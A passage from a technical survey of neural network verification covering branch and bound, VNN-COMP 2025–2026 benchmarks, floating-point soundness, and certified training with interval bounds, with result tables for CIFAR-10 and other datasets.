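Zhou and colleagues also use the conditions to shrink the input box. In the case p ≤ 0, for example, 2x₁ + x₂ cannot be positive. Since x₂ is at least −1, x₁ can be at most 0.5, and the verifier can replace its interval [−2, 2] with [−2, 0.5]. It can then evaluate its existing linear bounds on the smaller box. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, they report that this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for recomputing all the bounds. Their method, which also includes a more precise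 way of using the constraints, reduced the number of subproblems by as much as 96%.

When a network has only a few inputs, a verifier can cut their intervals instead, but for images, splitting neurons is usually more effective.

### Where the exponential cost returns

Once branch and bound has fixed the sign of every unstable ReLU's input, a linear program can solve each remaining subproblem exactly, so the method is complete for ReLU networks. But k unstable ReLUs can produce 2ᵏ subproblems. A graphics processor can bound thousands of them at once, but doubling its speed lets the search cover only one more level of the tree in the same time.

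In practice the tree is often much smaller because many branches end early. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists tree sizes between 163 and 2,535 nodes for five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, while a full tree with eleven splits on every path has 4,095. If an instance reaches its time limit, though, the recorded tree includes only the part explored by then.

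Ren and colleagues also save time by skipping nodes. The lower bound usually rises with each split along a path, so the verifier can jump ahead by fixing several neurons at once, find a provable subproblem, and then search back for the earliest one on that path. This reduced average running time by 17% to 30% on 500 verification problems.

### The size of current problems

The main public comparison of these tools is the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, with 553 networks and 3,618 problems. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised linear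 bounds with branch and bound, came first in 2026. Vibecheck came second. Its developers had the coding assistant Claude Code write it over two months.

The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns ten points for a correct proof or counterexample, zero for an undecided problem, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The table shows how much the problems differ in size.

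| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Inputs | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | Fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 images | Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s |
| CIFAR-100 images | Residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s |
| TinyImageNet images | Residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s |
| VGG-16, ImageNet images | Convolutional | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average |

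The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. Some VGG-16 problems let only one pixel change, which may leave most neurons stable, while others let all 150,528 inputs change. Another benchmark contains image generators, some of them transformers, with up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary.

The image-classifying transformers in the competition are tiny by current standards, with two or three layers and three attention heads. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so a verifier has to relax products as well as activation functions. The networks use batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear operation once training ends, in place of the usual layer normalisation. The perturbation radius is only 1/255, and the two networks classify about 60% of unperturbed images correctly.

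### Typical problems and worst cases

Competition problems are not a random sample. The designers of the transformer benchmark, for instance, removed images that a simple linear method could verify and images for which an attack found a counterexample. Results on whole test sets better reflect ordinary use. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on six convolutional networks that he had trained to be easy to verify, using 10,000 test images for each network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

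| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

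The verifier settled about 95% of the 60,000 cases, so typical problems for these networks are much easier than the worst case. That 95% includes misclassified images, which need no search. For the wide CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, about one in six correctly classified images remained undecided.

The undecided cases can also prevent a comparison between networks. Depending on how many of them are robust, the wide network at 2/255 is robust on between 60.28% and 74.61% of the images, and the standard one on between 66.04% and 72.62%. These ranges overlap, so even after 1,000 seconds per image it is unclear which network is more robust.

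The competition also includes networks that encode random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, built much like those in the hardness proofs. Their designer, Edoardo Manino, uses them mainly to test verifiers for mistakes, because he knows in advance which formulas are satisfiable.

Another benchmark shows that the difficulty depends on how a network is written, even for methods much tighter than interval arithmetic. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. A simple example is a neuron whose input z lies in [1, 3]. It is stable and outputs z, but so does

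2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which contains two unstable ReLUs. The benchmark pairs original networks with rewritten ones and allows three times as long for the latter.

One option for hard cases is to accept a weaker guarantee. Marzari and colleagues estimate the intermediate intervals from random inputs and then compute linear bounds as usual. With 4,603 samples, there is a 99% probability that at most 0.1% of the input region produces values beyond the estimate for one end of one neuron's range. The resulting robustness radii are up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case methods. But the bounds are not sound, because they may exclude outputs from a small part of the region, and an attacker can search for inputs there.

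### Proofs for real numbers and networks in floating point

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds the result of every operation, so even the order of additions can change its output. In double precision, for example, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ is 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 is 1. Software libraries and graphics processors order the additions for speed, and some may use a different order on each run.

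*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they contain the output that the deployed program produces. The paper proves that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness for interval analysis and its variants. Szász and colleagues also built networks that detect features of the computing environment, such as the precision and order of operations, and behave differently in deployment. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to these networks. An earlier paper, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020), presented efficient methods for finding inputs that contradict the proofs of two verifiers.

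Rounding usually changes an ordinary network's output very little, so it matters mainly when a proof succeeds by a tiny margin. The deliberately constructed networks are a greater concern when the user of a proof does not trust the network's supplier.

Interval arithmetic with outward rounding gives bounds that also hold for the deployed network if the precision and order of operations are fixed and the verifier performs the same operations in the same order. Linear methods need an extra step because backward substitution combines the weights in ways that the deployed program does not. The verifier can bound the rounding error separately and accept a proof only if its margin exceeds that bound.

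If the order of additions is not fixed, a sound bound must cover every order the hardware might use. Ten numbers can be added two at a time in 34,459,425 ways, counting a + b and b + a as the same. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is computationally much harder to achieve than theoretical soundness.

Counterexamples raise a similar problem. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small numerical tolerance, so one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the permitted region and computed its output with a fixed version of the software. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still earned points, but its counterexample did not overrule another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues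 acknowledge that the verdict on such borderline cases can still depend on the software and hardware.

A false proof that a property holds is harder to detect, because it may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. The benchmark SoundnessBench therefore includes properties with deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find.

Le and colleagues tested their verified decoder on real hardware by transmitting images from the ten CIFAR-10 classes between two radios and reconstructing them. The largest average pixel error they observed was 0.082, below the proven bound of 0.128. An error above the bound would have revealed a faulty proof, but staying below it does not confirm that the proof is correct. The true maximum could be anywhere between 0.082 and 0.128, so the test does not show how much of the difference comes from loose bounds.

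## Training networks so that their interval bounds are tight

A verifier works with fixed weights, but training can search for weights that make the network easy to bound. Certified training does this by computing bounds during training and penalising the network when they are too loose to prove the right answer. This avoids the conversion problem because training does not have to preserve a given function.

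### A loss for the worst case

Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the network is on the training examples. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss. If z_t is the score of the correct label t, and the other labels j have scores zⱼ, the loss is

ℓ(z, t) = log(1 + Σ exp(zⱼ − z_t)), with the sum over all j other than t.

It is close to 0 when the correct label is far ahead of the others.

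Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, add a second term for the worst case. For a training image x, they run interval arithmetic on the box of radius ε around x. Let ẑ(ε) be the worst scores that the bounds allow, with the correct label at its lower end and all other labels at their upper ends. The loss is then

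L = κ·ℓ(z, t) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(ẑ(ε), t),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of ordinary accuracy.

Suppose the correct label scores 4 and the only other label scores 2. The ordinary loss is 0.13. If the score intervals are [2, 5] and [1, 3], the worst case is 2 for the correct label and 3 for the other, which gives a loss of 1.31. For κ = ½ the total loss is 0.72. The optimiser can reduce this total by moving the two scores apart or by narrowing their intervals. Once the worst-case term falls below log 2, or about 0.69, interval arithmetic has proved the network robust at this image, because every exponential in the sum is then below 1, so every margin is positive.

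The interval bounds are computed from the weights by simple arithmetic, so gradient descent can optimize them as it does ordinary outputs. Computing them takes about as much work as evaluating the network two more times. For a small network on MNIST, Gowal and colleagues took 3.5 seconds per pass through the training images, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for an earlier method with tighter bounds.

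Applying the full radius from the start makes training unstable, so Gowal and colleagues begin with ε = 0, where both terms of the loss are equal, and slowly raise ε to its target while lowering κ from 1 to ½. The final training radius can exceed the test radius. Their best MNIST network for test radius 0.3 was trained at 0.4.

### Where tight bounds come from

A network of two linear layers without biases shows what the optimiser has to change. It multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and then by W₂. If every input coordinate can move by ε in either direction, the radii of the true output range and of the interval bounds are

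true radius = |W₂W₁|ε,
interval radius = |W₂|·|W₁|ε,

where |·| again means entrywise absolute values and the result is summed over the inputs. For W₁ = (1, 1) as a column and W₂ = (1, −1), the network computes the earlier example x − x. The true radius is |1 − 1|ε = 0, but the interval radius is (1 + 1)ε = 2ε.

Mao and colleagues define tightness as the true radius divided by the interval radius. It is 1 for exact bounds and near 0 for very loose ones. In the example, tightness is 0. Changing W₂ to (1, −½) gives a true radius of ½ε and an interval radius of 1½ε, so tightness rises to ⅓. With W₂ = (1, 0), it is 1.

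Each hidden neuron connects each input to each output by a path, which contributes the product of its two weights. The interval bounds are exact on every box if and only if, for each pair of input and output, no two paths have contributions of opposite sign. Networks with non-negative weights satisfy this condition, as do some networks with negative weights.

The condition is still very restrictive. If no weight is zero, the signs in the first row and first column of W₂W₁ determine all its other signs. For ten inputs and ten outputs, this leaves only 19 of the 100 signs free. It rules out even the map from (u, v) to (u + v, u − v), which has three positive coefficients and one negative one. Allowing zero weights makes this map possible, because W₂ can then copy the hidden neurons.

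At the start of training, the weights are random and the bounds are very loose. With d hidden neurons, each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of d terms with random signs, which mostly cancel and leave a total proportional to √d. The sum of their absolute values is proportional to d. Mao and colleagues calculate that the ratio of the expected radii is about 0.056 for d = 500, so the interval is about 18 times too wide. Their bound for deeper linear networks implies that the interval is at least 5,700 times too wide for six layers with at least 500 neurons each. Scaling all the weights down does not improve tightness, because it shrinks both radii by the same factor.

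Mao and colleagues also prove, under technical assumptions about linear networks, that during training with interval bounds, a small gradient step that reduces the extra loss caused by a positive ε does not loosen the bounds.

### How tight trained networks are

Exact output ranges are hard to compute for ReLU networks, so Mao and colleagues estimate tightness on boxes small enough that no ReLU switches on or off within them and the network is linear there. On a small MNIST network, this estimate differed from the exact tightness by at most 0.5% at radii up to 0.05, the training radius, and by 2.2% at radius 0.1.

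The five training methods compared on a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 include adversarial training, COLT, IBP-R and SABR. Adversarial training uses the worst perturbed images an attack can find and computes no bounds. COLT, which Balunović and Vechev introduced in 2020, trains with a relaxation tighter than intervals. IBP-R adds interval bounds as a weak penalty. SABR computes interval bounds for a small box around an adversarial image, inside the full box of allowed perturbations. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.

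| Training method | Radius | Tightness | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| Intervals | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not given |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
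| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| Intervals | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

For the adversarially trained network at 2/255, the interval bounds are about a thousand times too wide. The comparison does not include ordinarily trained networks, but their bounds are probably about as loose, because Mao and colleagues found that tightness barely changed when they reduced the radius of adversarial training to as little as 10⁻⁵, where it hardly differs from ordinary training.

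Interval training at a radius of 8/255 gives bounds only about 2% too wide. Gowal and colleagues had already observed a similar effect in certified accuracy. On their network for that radius, interval arithmetic alone certified 31.56% of the test images, and a much slower exact method raised this only to 32.04%. At 2/255, the exact method raised the figure more, from 44.12% to 50.02%.

Tighter interval bounds do not always give higher certified accuracy. At 2/255, interval training has by far the tightest bounds in the table and the lowest certified accuracy. COLT certifies 60.7% of the images even though its interval bounds are about a hundred times too wide, because the final proofs use a stronger verifier.

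The network's depth and width also matter. Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with interval bounds at radius 2/255. Interval arithmetic could certify the largest share of training images at seven layers. Widening a seven-layer network by factors of up to 16 kept increasing this share, but by smaller and smaller amounts. These results fit the calculation for random weights, in which tightness falls exponentially with depth but only as the inverse square root of width.

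### The results so far

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% of the CIFAR-10 test images at radius 8/255. Their accuracy on unperturbed images was 49.49%, compared with 83.34% for ordinary training with the same choice of architectures. By 2020, COLT had raised certified accuracy at radius 2/255 from their 50.02% to about 60%, but it certified fewer images than they did at 8/255.

The main recent methods mix interval bounds with adversarial training. MTL-IBP, for example, trains on a weighted average of the loss on an adversarial image and the upper bound on the worst-case loss computed from intervals. This average can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so it is not a sound bound. The certificates remain sound because a verifier checks the trained network separately.

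*CTBENCH* (2024) compared such methods under equal conditions. Almost all of them improved on their published results, and the advantage of the newer methods over older ones shrank considerably. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) then automatically searched 300 combinations of settings per benchmark for the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, rather than for a single best network.

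Two further methods train a network to imitate a teacher, a second network that has had adversarial training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes CC-DIST, in which the new network learns to reproduce the teacher's internal features. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, in which the new network learns to give the teacher's label probabilities even on adversarial images. Both methods add a loss based on interval bounds.

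The table gives ordinary accuracy first and certified accuracy second, all for CIFAR-10. "Retuned" marks results from the automatic search.

| Training method | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, 2024 benchmark | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP, 2024 benchmark | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% |
| Intervals, retuned 2026 | 71.40% / 55.54% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| SABR, retuned 2026 | 81.96% / 64.11% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
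| MTL-IBP, retuned 2026 | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| CC-DIST, 2026 | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% |
| AD-CERT, 2026 | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% |

At 2/255, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in the table, and the retuned SABR network has the highest ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, certified accuracy has risen by less than four percentage points since 2018, and plain interval training remains within half a point of the best result in the table. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

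Differences of half a percentage point are weak evidence that one method is better than another. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-DIST with their own teacher and settings, its certified accuracy at 2/255 fell from the published 64.60% to 59.80%. They acknowledge that further tuning might close part of this gap. Many researchers also choose their settings using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images to choose them, the trade-offs on the test set became worse in every comparison, so published figures are probably somewhat too high.

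### The paradox of tighter relaxations

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that, with an ideal optimiser, training with tighter bounds achieves certified accuracy at least as high as training with looser ones. If one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, it certifies every image that the other certifies, whatever the network's weights.

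In practice, training with tighter bounds gave lower certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.3. A network trained with intervals reached 86.8%. The same network reached 70.2% when trained with CROWN, whose linear bounds are much tighter, and 83.7% with hBox, which is provably tighter than interval arithmetic. Since the theorem rules out tightness itself as the cause, gradient descent must have found worse weights when training with the tighter bounds.

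Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the loss. One is that it can jump. hBox keeps the exact linear formula for ReLUs whose input cannot change sign, but replaces the output of every other ReLU with an interval. Take x − ReLU(x + c) with x in [0, 1]. At c = 0 the ReLU is always active, so hBox cancels the two copies of x and gets [0, 0]. At c = −0.001 the ReLU's input can be negative, and the bounds become [−0.999, 1]. The gradient at c = 0 does not reflect this jump. Interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] at c = 0 and [−0.999, 1] at c = −0.001, so its bounds are looser at c = 0 but change smoothly. CROWN's loss can also jump, because the line that bounds a ReLU from below switches between slopes 0 and 1.

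The other property is sensitivity, meaning that the bounds are strongly nonlinear in the weights. The slopes of the linear bounds depend on the weights of earlier layers, and substitution multiplies these slopes together.

Other researchers had suggested that tighter relaxations regularise the network too strongly, restricting its weights more than is useful. Mao and colleagues' measurements do not support this for COLT, which leaves the interval bounds loose and the ordinary accuracy high.

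If the shape of the loss is the problem, smoothing it should help. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) tests this by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which turns a jump into a slope. One version uses only values of the loss, and another also uses gradients and needs much less computation. With smoothing, training with tight relaxations gave better results than the leading methods in many settings on the same network architecture. This is good evidence for the explanation by Jovanović and colleagues. Intervals may still be the better choice for a given amount of computation, since they need little enough to train larger networks.

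Even before smoothing, interval training did not always give the best results. In the comparison of five methods, COLT certified 60.7% at 2/255 and interval training 51.3%, but interval training certified more at 8/255. Gowal and colleagues likewise reported that an earlier method with tighter bounds did better than theirs on CIFAR-10 only at 2/255. The paradox is therefore strongest at large radii.

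### Why certified accuracy remains low

Better verification of trained networks would now raise certified accuracy only slightly. Melis and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, on the AD-CERT network for radius 8/255. The network kept the correct label on 36.69% of the test images, and the verifier certified 35.84%, which leaves only 0.85% in doubt. The network classifies another 17% correctly without perturbation, but an attack succeeded on them. At radius 2/255, 3.3% are in doubt. Most of the gap between standard and certified accuracy is therefore due to a lack of robustness, which leaves the question of why training does not find more robust networks.

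One answer is that the optimiser fails. The smoothing results and the improvement in ordinary accuracy from better tuning support this. But at 8/255, neither the automatic search nor the newer losses raised certified accuracy by much. All these methods use gradient descent on similar networks, so a very different optimiser might do better.

The networks may also be too small. The existence theorems guarantee tight bounds only for networks that are large enough, and Mao and colleagues show that boxes can require more neurons than points do. If the data vary in only k directions within a much larger input space, a linear layer with k neurons can encode every point without loss, but passing a box through it and back widens the box. For k = 100, layer-by-layer interval arithmetic makes the box about 64 times as wide, whereas the smallest box around the true result is about 8 times as wide as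 the original. In practice, doubling the width of a seven-layer network raised SABR's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point. With plain interval training at 8/255, certified accuracy fell slightly, from 34.17% to 33.98%. Moderately wider networks are therefore not enough, though much wider ones might be.

Mao and colleagues favour over-regularisation as the explanation for the lost accuracy. Tight interval bounds require the paths through a network to agree in sign, which rules out many useful functions. When the researchers shrank the box in SABR at 2/255, tightness fell, and both ordinary and certified accuracy rose until tightness dropped below about 0.5. The AD-CERT networks have lower ordinary accuracy than their teachers, by 9.5 points at 2/255 and 19.9 points at 8/255. Teacher and student share an architecture, so that architecture can represent more accurate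 classifiers, but no teacher could be certified on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image. At 8/255, weaker regularisation mainly raises ordinary accuracy. In the automatic search, one MTL-IBP network had 54.18% ordinary and 35.27% certified accuracy, and another had 55.29% and 34.49%.

Overlapping boxes with different labels also limit the certified accuracy of any classifier, but they cannot explain why ReLU networks stay near 36% at a radius of 8/255, because SortNet reaches 40.39% at that radius, with an ordinary accuracy of 54.84%. SortNet is built so that its outputs never change by more than its inputs. Its design is not a general solution, because at 2/255 it certifies only 56.94%, well below the best ReLU networks.
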